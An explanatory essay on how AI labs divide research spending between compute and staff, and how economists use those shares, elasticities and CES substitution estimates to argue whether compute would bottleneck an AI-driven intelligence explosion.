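# Compute and staff spending at AI labs as evidence about how AI research is produced

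## What AI labs buy when they do research

AI labs develop large machine-learning models, above all the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's research depends mainly on people and computing power ("compute"). Researchers propose and judge ideas, and engineers turn them into working code. For compute, labs rent or buy specialised chips, mostly GPUs, and they often measure it in GPU-hours. Labs also pay for data, but hardly any figures on that spending are public.

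Parts of these budgets are now public, through company accounts, stock-market filings and press reports. Economists have started to use them as evidence about what limits the pace of AI research, which is hard to study directly. A lab could be held back by a shortage of good researchers or of chips to test their ideas on, and how it divides its money may be a clue to which.

### One idea, from proposal to released model

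AI researchers who described their work to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave similar accounts of forming a hypothesis, running experiments, reading the results and starting again. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this cycle into six categories and more than sixty tasks.

When a researcher proposes a change to, for example, the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, the lab's initial spending is mostly on wages. These pay for reading, thinking, arguing with colleagues and writing the code. Epoch AI's interviewees said that coming up with hypotheses is quick but implementing them is slow, so most of the wages spent on a new idea probably pay for building and debugging the test.

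The next step is a cheap trial on a small model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, describes such trials first-hand in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It ran them while preparing SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In its standard trial, called an ablation, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, or word fragments, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Such a run takes about a day and a half on eight H100 chips, or some 300 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the range in Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), that costs roughly $450 to $900. An engineer on $110,000 to $220,000 a year earns about as much in one working day, so wages can easily exceed the compute bill at this scale.

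If the change hurts the small model, the team can rule it out with some confidence. If it helps, the team needs a bigger test, because Hugging Face found that small-scale gains do not always carry over. For SmolLM3, this meant training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. That took nearly seven times the computation of the small trial but used less than 1% of the 11 trillion tokens in the final run. The gap between the test and the final run is wider for bigger models. The Chinese lab Moonshot ran some of the ablations for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on a model with 3 billion. Since most of the code already exists, a larger test multiplies the compute bill but need not add many researcher hours. Wages at this stage largely pay for people to watch the run, catch faults and get it going again, which Epoch AI lists as a separate group of tasks.

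Staff then have to judge whether the change helped, which is another wage cost. If it did, the team adds it to the baseline for testing the next idea. If not, the team drops it, and no released model reflects the money spent on it.

The surviving changes go into the final training run, which produces the released model. The run includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Compute is the main input at this step. SmolLM3's main pretraining run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, and Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. That headcount is for carrying out a known recipe and excludes the earlier work of finding it.

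Those earlier steps also use a lot of compute. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used 161,280 GPU-hours on more than 100 ablations, debugging and a restart, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured a much higher proportion for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, where development took 82% of 8.34 million GPU-hours. Part of the difference is that Hugging Face's count covers pretraining, while Olmo 3's also includes the post-training stages, each with its own round of experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute in Olmo 3's pretraining and more than 91% in its post-training. Commercial labs seem to resemble Olmo 3 more than SmolLM3, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three companies.

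Ideas also differ greatly in how much compute they need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining innovations in the Llama and DeepSeek model families to the papers that introduced them, and added up the compute used to develop each. Nine needed a negligible number of operations because they were more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent work, although testing such a method at scale can occupy many chips for a short time. About half of the 36 could each have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, was developed through experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

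Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, and many also leave out later checks at scale, which may take far more compute than the first test. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. A lab's budget is an average over all these cases, and the next idea may need a very different amount of compute.

### The kinds of compute

A figure for compute spending means little unless we know what the compute was for. Experiment compute is the compute a lab uses to test ideas, including failed runs. Final training runs produce the models a lab releases. R&D compute is the total of these two plus the compute used for synthetic data (training material that models generate) and for models the lab never releases. Product inference is running finished models for customers and users. Internal inference is running models inside the lab,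 including AI agents that do research work.

These categories are defined by purpose, so the same operation can fall under several of them. Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, requires a model to generate many long answers, which are then used to train it. For the larger of Olmo 3's reasoning models, Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy used in its own post-training to generating those answers. This is technically inference, the same operation that serves a chatbot's users, but its purpose makes it part of a final training run, or of an experiment if the team was only trying out a setting.

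Labs also define their own spending categories and do not always explain them. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending separate "training" from "research" compute, but Epoch AI could not determine how OpenAI distinguishes the two, so it combines them as R&D.

Internal inference is the newest of these costs and the hardest to classify. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't give the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's researchers use the model to diagnose failures, optimise training systems, run experiments and interpret results. A lab would otherwise pay people to do much of this work. Part of a lab's cognitive labour, meaning research thinking and engineering done by either people or AI systems,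 therefore now appears in its accounts as compute.

Writers use "compute" to mean different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it in its model for the inference that runs automated researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat research compute as an input separate from cognitive labour, and distinguish it from the compute used for training and inference. More compute for running automated researchers can replace people, whereas more research compute lets people, or their automated replacements, run more experiments to test their ideas.

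### The production function and the staff share

A research production function is the relation between the inputs to research and the rate of progress they yield. Whitfill and Wu write it for an AI lab as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and dA/dt the speed at which it improves. K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, and F combines them into a single quantity of research effort. The exponent φ captures how progress already made affects the difficulty of making more. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for the waste that arises when many researchers work in parallel; θ sets the overall scale. Everything about people against compute lies inside F, and above all in how far more of one can make up for less of the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

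Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the function's output by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple version of this measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They acknowledge that a fuller account would also cover how well models do on practical tasks. They list more inputs than Whitfill and Wu do, because they separate human labour, experiment compute and the inference used to run AI researchers.

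No lab publishes its production function, but its spending on each input is at least partly visible. The usual summary is the staff share, which is spending on employees divided by spending on employees plus compute. Its value depends heavily on which compute is counted. A hypothetical lab might spend $1 billion on staff and, on compute, $2 billion for experiments, $1 billion for final training runs and $2 billion for product inference. Its staff share would be 33% counting only experiment compute, 25% counting final training runs as well, and 17% counting all compute.

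### Why the split matters

People are interested in this ratio largely because AI systems might take over AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a software feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, better algorithms yield better AI, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. If human labour limits research today, AI that replaces researchers could speed progress greatly. The gain would be smaller if experiments are the limit, because a vast new workforce of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

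Sources disagree about which case holds. Researchers who spoke to Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to constrain progress even with abundant cognitive labour, but guessed that progress might still be 2 to 20 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance this constraint would take effect only late, because AI could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed.

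In the dispute over how AI research is produced, analysts use lab budgets to calculate the shares of spending that go to staff and compute. They treat each share as a measure of how important that input is to research. They then interpret changes in the shares as substitution of compute for people, or as automation of the work people did. Each of these inferences needs its own premises, so the conclusions can be wrong even if the spending figures are accurate.

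Calculating each input's share of research spending from a lab's budget requires accounts that separate researchers from sales staff and compute for experiments from compute for serving customers. The accounts must also put a sensible value on pay in company stock. Such accounts are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues name the division of R&D spending among inputs as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and they found no data on the share spent on inference for research.

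Using an input's share of spending to measure its importance requires an assumption about how labs behave. If a lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research effort it wants, and doubling every input would double that effort, then an input's share of cost equals its output elasticity. This elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when that input alone rises by 1%. The assumption does not hold for a lab that cannot hire as many staff or rent as much compute as it wants at the going price.

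Inferring substitution or automation from a changing share requires ruling out other causes of the change. If a lab's staff share of spending falls from 30% to 20% in two years, compute may have become cheaper relative to wages, and the lab may have used more of it in place of people. Or its models may have grown so large that every realistic experiment costs more, even though the lab needs researchers as much as before. Or AI agents may have taken over work that employees used to do, which moves its cost from the payroll to the compute bill. Each of these could produce the same ten-point fall in the accounts.

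## When a spending share measures an input's effect on output

An input's output elasticity is the percentage gain in research effort (F in the production function) from 1% more of that input. It is hard to measure directly because a lab would have to change its number of chips while keeping its staff the same, or the reverse, and labs rarely have a reason to do that. Spending shares are easier to find, so economists use them to estimate elasticity, but this works only under certain conditions.

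### How the result follows

Suppose a lab wants a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible. It buys K units of compute at a price r and L units of labour at a wage w. Let F_K be the extra effort from one more unit of compute, and F_L the extra effort from one more unit of labour. At the cheapest mix,

F_K / r = F_L / w

which means that the last dollar buys as much extra effort in compute as it does in staff. If staff gave more per dollar, the lab could move a dollar from chips to salaries and get more research for the same money.

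The output elasticities are ε_K = F_K · K / F and ε_L = F_L · L / F. Putting them into the first equation gives

ε_L / ε_K = wL / rK

so the two elasticities stand in the same ratio as the two bills. One more assumption turns that ratio into actual numbers. Under constant returns to scale, 1% more of both inputs yields 1% more effort, so the elasticities add up to 1, and

ε_L = wL / (wL + rK)

The right-hand side is the staff share. Economists often make assumptions like these. For example, Autor and Kausik (2026) assume a competitive economy with constant returns when they study how labour's share of output relates to wages in *Resolving the automation paradox*.

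If a lab spends 25 on staff and 75 on experiments, and the conditions hold, its labour elasticity is 0.25 and its compute elasticity is 0.75. One extra unit of money buys either 4% more staff or 1.33% more compute. Either would raise effort by 1%, so the lab has no reason to change how it splits its budget. If both elasticities were instead 0.5, moving 1% of the budget from experiments to staff would add 2% to effort and take away about 0.7%, for a net gain of about 1.3%. A lab that knew this would keep moving money to staff until the gain was gone.

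These elasticities measure how inputs affect research effort, not progress. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the rate of progress depends on effort raised to the power λ, where λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, then 1% more staff increases this lab's effort by 0.25% but its rate of progress by only 0.19%. The elasticities also hold only for small changes in inputs, except in the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1 and each elasticity is a fixed exponent.

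### Whether AI labs meet the conditions

The derivation assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants, immediately, at a price that its own purchases do not affect. When this is false, the rule still works if we replace each price with the input's shadow price, which is what one more unit is worth to the lab. Let s be the staff share, and let m be the ratio of compute's shadow price to its actual price, divided by the same ratio for staff. Then

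ε_L = s / (s + m(1 − s))

If m is 1, the staff share equals the labour elasticity. If an extra chip is worth twice its price while staff are worth what they cost, m is 2, and the lab with a 25% staff share has a labour elasticity of 0.14. If m is one half, that lab's labour elasticity is 0.40.

Labs cannot adjust their compute freely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases when it filed to go public. It must pay much of that regardless of how much its customers use. Adding capacity also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that renting a modest number of GPUs takes close to no time, buying tens of thousands takes half a year, building data centres takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. That works out at roughly one more year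 for every tenfold increase in compute.

A lab that has outgrown its contracts has less compute than it wants at the price it pays, so its m is above 1 and its staff share is higher than its labour elasticity. If a lab contracted for more compute than it needed, its m is below 1 and its staff share is lower than its labour elasticity. Slow hiring also matters, because a lab with vacancies it would fill at current pay has a staff share that is too low. Delays probably affect both inputs at the fast-growing labs, and outsiders can't easily tell which input is further from its ideal level.

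An input's spending share still equals its elasticity when the input is expensive, as long as the lab's own buying doesn't move the price. Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs that labs use, earns large margins on them, but a lab that takes the price as given responds by buying fewer chips. If the lab's buying raises the price, the spending share is too low. For example, a lab with ten top researchers on $1 million each might have to offer $1.1 million to attract an eleventh, and raise the other ten to match. The eleventh researcher would then cost the lab $2.1 million, although the accounts would show average pay of $1.1 million. The lab would stop hiring while one more researcher was still worth about twice that average, so its staff share would be below the elasticity for staff. A lab large enough to push up GPU prices would have too low a compute share for the same reason.

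A different price problem arises when companies own their chips, because their books show what they paid rather than what the chips would fetch today. *The AI Compute Squeeze* (MBI Deep Dives, 2026) reports that Meta has received offers for its compute at "multiples" of its own cost. Meta gives up that income if it keeps a chip for research, and a lab that could use the chip to serve paying customers gives up income too. Historical cost then understates compute spending and overstates the staff share.

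Rationing has the same effect. A lab that wants more chips at the listed price but cannot get them would have paid more, so its compute bill is smaller than the compute is worth to it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns cloud customers that many contracts require the provider only to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply capacity, and that providers often keep the right to decide who gets it. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, told investors in August 2026 that it was largely sold out, even of older chips. MBI Deep Dives suspects that Nvidia has held its prices below what buyers would pay, because customers' access to capital is the tighter limit. If so, some buyers willing to pay the listed price will not get chips.

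Still, much of this looks more like high prices than rationing. Nebius, another company that rents out GPUs, could have sold all its planned 2027 capacity on current terms, but it held some back because it expected to charge more later, according to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*. A lab that is willing to pay can probably get some extra chips, and the price it pays is then a rough guide to the shadow price.

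Constant returns are an assumption about how research works, and spending data cannot confirm it. If 1% more of every input gave 1.2% more effort, the elasticities would add up to 1.2, and a 25% staff share would mean a labour elasticity of 0.30. If it gave 0.8% more, the labour elasticity would be 0.20. The staff share therefore understates the labour elasticity under increasing returns and overstates it under diminishing returns. The compute share is wrong by the same proportion, so the ratio of the two shares still equals the ratio of the two elasticities. Leaving out an input also makes the other shares too high. If our example lab spent another 10 on data, its labour elasticity would be 25/110, or 0.23, instead of 0.25.

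The derivation also treats this year's spending as the cost of this year's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A lab in such a race will spend more to get more research, but it still gains from buying that research cheaply, so the split between compute and staff can remain correct. The split will be wrong if some of the money buys something else. The staff share will be too low if current research spending includes chips reserved for research or customers in later years, and too high if it includes extra pay to stop researchers joining a competitor.

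Despite these problems, the shares may be useful as a first approximation. Labs spend billions on research and have a strong incentive to notice if shifting money between staff and compute would produce much more of it. Some of the errors also cancel. If researchers and chips are both worth 50% more than they cost, m is still 1. For the lab that spends 25 on staff and 75 on experiments, values of m between one half and 2 give a compute elasticity between 0.60 and 0.86 and a labour elasticity between 0.14 and 0.40. Throughout that range, extra compute would help this lab more than the same percentage of extra staff. But the labour elasticity, which matters most for predicting what happens when AI makes research labour abundant, varies nearly threefold.

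### Anthropic's two prices for compute

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid very different prices for similar compute. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year commitments.

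Short-term compute alone cost Anthropic more in the third quarter than all compute did in an average quarter of the first half. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's total for the first half, which comes to about $4.5 billion a quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

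The derivation needs the marginal price, which is the price of one more unit of compute. Dividing Anthropic's compute bill by the amount of compute would give the average price, which is lower because it includes cheaper multi-year contracts. Anthropic has not said how large the difference is, but Nebius's prices give some idea. According to MBI Deep Dives, Nebius was charging $20 million to $25 million per megawatt for contracts of one to three years, and negotiating deals at $40 million to $50 million for periods of up to six months. A five-year deal with Meta probably costs $10 million to $13 million. Even the one- to three-year contracts were priced well above Nebius's average, which The Energy Mag puts at about $12 million a year per megawatt across its 2026 capacity. Short-term compute could thus cost two to four times as much as long-term compute, depending on which contracts one compares.

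Suppose the lab in the earlier example pays a premium of this size. Of its 75 in compute spending, 45 goes to multi-year contracts at a price of 1 per unit and 30 to short-term contracts at a price of 2, so it has 60 units of compute. At the marginal price these are worth 120, so the labour elasticity is 25/145, or 0.17, rather than the 0.25 calculated from the accounts. If the short-term price is 4, the labour elasticity is 0.11.

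The correction may be too large for research. Anthropic's $5.0 billion covers more than experiments, and much of the extra demand came from customers. If the company can move work freely between chips, the source of the demand doesn't matter, because running an experiment on a cheap chip means renting an expensive one for a customer. But if some chips or contracts suit only one kind of work, the marginal price of an experiment could be lower than the correction assumes.

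The right compute price to use also depends on the time horizon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. A researcher who joins today may stay for years, so it makes little sense to compare their whole employment with a price that could fall within a few quarters. The short-term price is suitable for estimating what more compute would have added to research that quarter, but the multi-year price is a better guide to a lab's planned mix of compute and staff over several years.

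Part of the premium may also pay for flexibility. Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors say either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic benefits from the right to leave, but SpaceX's right to do the same makes the capacity less dependable. A comparison of short-term and multi-year prices therefore reflects these terms as well as the value of the chips.

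### Two published elasticities

Two analyses of how AI might speed up research have used spending shares this way, with very different results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is about technological progress in general. In its main model, research effort depends only on cognitive labour, but a footnote adds physical inputs (physical labour and capital such as lab equipment). The footnote combines cognitive labour and physical inputs in Cobb-Douglas form and gives cognitive labour an elasticity of 0.7, because labour makes up roughly 70% of R&D spending in US survey data. It also sets λ at 0.75.

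Suppose progress is to become ten times faster while physical inputs stay fixed. If physical inputs played no role, cognitive labour would have to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 22. With an elasticity of 0.7, the factor is 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)), or about 80, which is 3.73 times as large. To sustain a given rate of progress afterwards, cognitive labour must grow about 43% faster than it would otherwise need to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as a manageable obstacle because, even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. The main text adds that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that fast progress in fields such as mathematics could make up for slow progress elsewhere.

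Researchers writing for Epoch AI estimated a compute elasticity of about 0.67 for AI labs, which leaves 0.33 for labour. They first calculated a compute share of 59% from OpenAI's 2024 budget, using $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. The share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff and included stock pay and a broader range of R&D spending. They averaged the two figures and acknowledged that the method depends on competitive markets.

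They asked whether AI that improves its own software would make progress accelerate. Let β stand for 1 − φ in the previous section's production function, so that β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the algorithms while compute stays fixed, progress accelerates only if ε_L · λ/β is greater than 1. The team's central estimates of λ/β from counts of published papers were above 1. Multiplying them by an ε_L of one third brought them all below 1, so the feedback loop would weaken over time.

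The table uses both labour elasticities in the same formulas to show how much the results depend on which one is chosen. It keeps λ at 0.75, holds physical inputs or compute fixed, and rounds 0.33 to one third.

| | Labour elasticity 0.7 | Labour elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from ten times more cognitive labour | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Cognitive labour needed for progress to become ten times faster | 80 times more | 10,000 times more |
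| Growth in cognitive labour needed for a century of progress in a decade | about 9,000-fold | about 200-million-fold |
| Value of λ/β above which software progress accelerates | 1.4 | 3 |

The row on a century of progress uses the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. With a labour elasticity of 0.7, the ten-million-fold growth in the paper's conservative scenario is far more than enough. With an elasticity of 0.33, that growth is too small by a factor of about twenty, though the growth of about 10^14 in the aggressive scenario would still be enough. Holding physical inputs fixed for ten years is a pessimistic assumption, because a world with that much research labour would build more laboratories and chips.

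The two numbers are compatible. Research across the US economy includes much work that needs less equipment per person than training language models does, so its labour share could well be higher than OpenAI's. Using the 0.7 for an AI lab or the 0.33 for technology as a whole would be a mistake.

The estimate for OpenAI is also less precise than a single figure suggests. At the lower compute share of 59%, a tenfold speed-up needs about 1,800 times more cognitive labour. At 75%, a share drawn from the same year's budget, it needs about 215,000 times more. An error in the price of compute would matter just as much. If OpenAI's marginal compute had cost twice the average, the labour elasticity would be 0.20 instead of 0.33, and the tenfold speed-up would need more than four million times as much cognitive labour. Extrapolations this large also assume that the elasticity stays the same however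 abundant labour becomes, which cannot be tested with a spending share from a single year.

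## Substitution between compute and researchers, and what makes an input binding

If AI multiplied a lab's research labour a thousandfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, the lab's output elasticities could change. The size of the change would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

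### The CES function and its spending shares

Most of the debate uses a production function in which σ is the same for every mix of inputs. Economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. Robert Solow introduced it in 1956 and Kenneth Arrow and colleagues extended it in 1961, long before anyone studied the economics of AI development, as *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. Whitfill and Wu use it for research effort:

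F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ is another way of writing σ, and is negative for complements, zero when σ is 1 and positive for substitutes. Doubling both inputs doubles F. When σ is 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ · L^(1−γ). As σ approaches zero, the lab needs its inputs in fixed proportions, just as an extra lorry adds nothing without a driver.

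For the CES function, the condition for the cheapest mix gives

K/L = [γ/(1 − γ)]^σ · (w/r)^σ

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. Multiplying L/K by w/r then gives the ratio of staff spending to compute spending:

wL/rK = [(1 − γ)/γ]^σ · (w/r)^(1−σ)

So the ratio is proportional to (w/r)^(1−σ). Higher wages raise spending per researcher, but they also lead the lab to use fewer researchers per chip, and σ determines which effect is larger.

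Suppose a lab spends equally on compute and staff, and compute then becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the lab raises compute per researcher only 3.2-fold, so the staff share of spending rises to about 76%. If σ is 1, compute per researcher rises tenfold, which exactly offsets the lower price, and the staff share stays at 50%. If σ is 2, compute per researcher rises a hundredfold and the staff share falls to about 9%.

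### What people mean by a bottleneck

Someone who calls compute the bottleneck in AI research may only mean that labs spend most of their money on it. If the conditions for inferring elasticities from budgets hold, this larger share shows that 1% more compute adds more research effort than 1% more labour.

Others call an input binding when one more unit would help a lot, which is a claim about marginal product. A lab may gain millions of dollars a year from one more top researcher even if its whole staff accounts for a quarter of its spending, because it employs few such people. Very high salaries are evidence that an extra researcher is worth that much, but they do not show that extra chips would be useless without extra researchers.

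Predicting the effects of automation requires knowing whether an input is binding, meaning that it caps research effort so that adding more of the other input eventually achieves almost nothing. In the CES function, an input is binding whenever σ is below 1, even if its share is small or its marginal product is low.

To see why, measure everything relative to today. Let s be the staff share, and assume it equals the labour elasticity. If labour grows by a factor l and compute by a factor k, research effort grows by a factor of

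[s·l^ρ + (1 − s)·k^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and this becomes 1/(s/l + (1 − s)/k). For a lab with a 25% staff share, ten times more compute and the same staff give 1/(0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1 times as much effort. Even unlimited compute gives at most 1/0.25, or 4 times, because staff limit the lab's effort despite being the smaller item in its budget. The labour elasticity rises from 0.25 to 0.77 when compute grows tenfold.

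The same lab gains much less from extra labour. If compute is fixed, ten times as much labour raises effort by 29%, and unlimited labour raises it by at most 33%. If σ were 1, ten times as much labour would raise effort by 78%, and there would be no limit to how far more labour could raise it.

In general, the ceiling is (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the fixed input's share. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's research effort.

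| σ | ρ | Unlimited labour, compute 50% of spending | Unlimited labour, compute 75% of spending | Unlimited compute, staff 25% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 32 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 4.2 | about 1,000 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000 | 18 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | none |

Whether there is a ceiling depends only on σ, but its height also depends heavily on the shares. When σ is close to 1, small differences in σ change the height a great deal.

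### The compute bottleneck argument

Compute could hold back even fully automated research, because new ideas need testing. A vast AI workforce could design experiments better and waste fewer of them, but these improvements would eventually run out. Since ideas get harder to find, each further advance would need more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

Whitfill and Wu express this in terms of σ, using the same feedback loop as before, in which better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce while compute stays fixed. If σ is exactly 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + (1 − γ)λ exceeds 1, which is the earlier condition on ε_L · λ/β in different notation. If σ is above 1, φ + λ > 1 is enough, because labour can make up for the missing compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, so progress becomes explosive only if φ >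 1. Progress would then be explosive even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Some indirect evidence suggests that σ is low. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. That would make compute a complement to research labour. This evidence is weak, though, since growing investment in computing could have sped up both.

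Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, examines an Epoch AI post that takes a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing and concludes that a feedback loop in software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the calculation with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights on compute and labour, and finds that software progress could reach at most about 6 times today's speed. He puts the range of economic estimates of ρ at −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to a σ of 0.45 to 0.87 and maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's.

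Davidson treats the weights as less important than ρ, but his equal split gives labour a larger share than either of Epoch AI's two figures for OpenAI. If compute's share is 75%, the higher figure, his ceiling of 6 on the pace of progress falls to 2 and his ceiling of 100 falls to 7. At the lower figure of 59%, they fall to about 4 and 34. His calculation also assumes that the pace is proportional to research effort (λ = 1). If λ is below 1, the ceilings are lower still.

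### What manufacturing plants can tell us

The 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. The published version (2021) gives 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole. Oberfield and Raval compared plants in places with different wages, and used local climate, among other things, to isolate wage differences that did not come from the plants' own technology. They found a σ of about 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant. The figure for the whole sector is higher because, when wages rise, customers also switch to goods from plants that use less labour.

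Their simplest model combines the two effects as

σ_total = (1 − χ)·σ_plant + χ·ε

where ε measures how readily customers switch between plants' products, and χ, between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their capital shares. An AI lab could do something similar by moving effort between projects. Suppose half its spending goes to projects where compute is 55% of the cost and half to projects where it is 95%, which makes χ about 0.21. If σ is 0.4 within each project and ε is 2, σ for the whole lab is 0.74. If the lab needs results from both kinds of project, ε might be 0.2, and σ for the whole lab would be only 0.36.

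Davidson expects the first of these cases. He argues there may be several routes to much better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, generating better training data or building better software around existing models. A lab with abundant labour would take whichever route needed the least extra compute. Barnett's finding that innovations differ greatly in their compute requirements suggests that labs have some room to do this. It doesn't show that the low-compute routes lead far enough, or that a lab can keep making progress on them while neglecting the compute-intensive ones.

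The manufacturing figure may also be too low over longer periods. Davidson notes that longer-run estimates of σ tend to be higher, and he cites a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whatever inputs they have in abundance. Consistent with this, Oberfield and Raval find that σ lies between their main estimate and 1 when they allow the available technology to respond to prices. In factories such changes take years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the reorganisation requires large experiments.

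He also objects to the size of the extrapolation. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold in the data behind such estimates, whereas automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. This is a strong reason to distrust any particular ceiling taken from manufacturing, though the true ceiling could be higher or lower.

### Better researchers and cheaper experiments

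Manufacturing data record the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster, which a headcount doesn't measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a model that measures research labour in a single unit implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one.

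Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, having better researchers can't be equivalent to just having more of them in the CES function, at least for the lab with a 25% staff share and a σ of 0.5, where unlimited labour adds only 33% to output. A good researcher also chooses more informative experiments and stops hopeless ones early, which makes each chip more productive. In the formula, this raises effective compute (K) as well as effective labour (L), so output can rise by more than 33%.

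Better algorithms could have the same effect. If an advance halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Davidson argues that this undermines the bottleneck argument, which assumes that the number of experiments is fixed.

That reply works only if experiments can stay the same size in terms of ability. A lab may instead need experiments close to the scale of its newest models, because results from small models don't always carry over. Whitfill and Wu write the number of such near-frontier experiments as

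E = x · K_research / K_training

where K_training is the compute for training frontier models and x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If K_research equals K_training, the lab can afford one full-size experiment, or 1,000 experiments if runs a thousandth of the size are good enough. An algorithmic improvement makes the experiment and the frontier model more efficient by the same proportion, so it leaves E unchanged.

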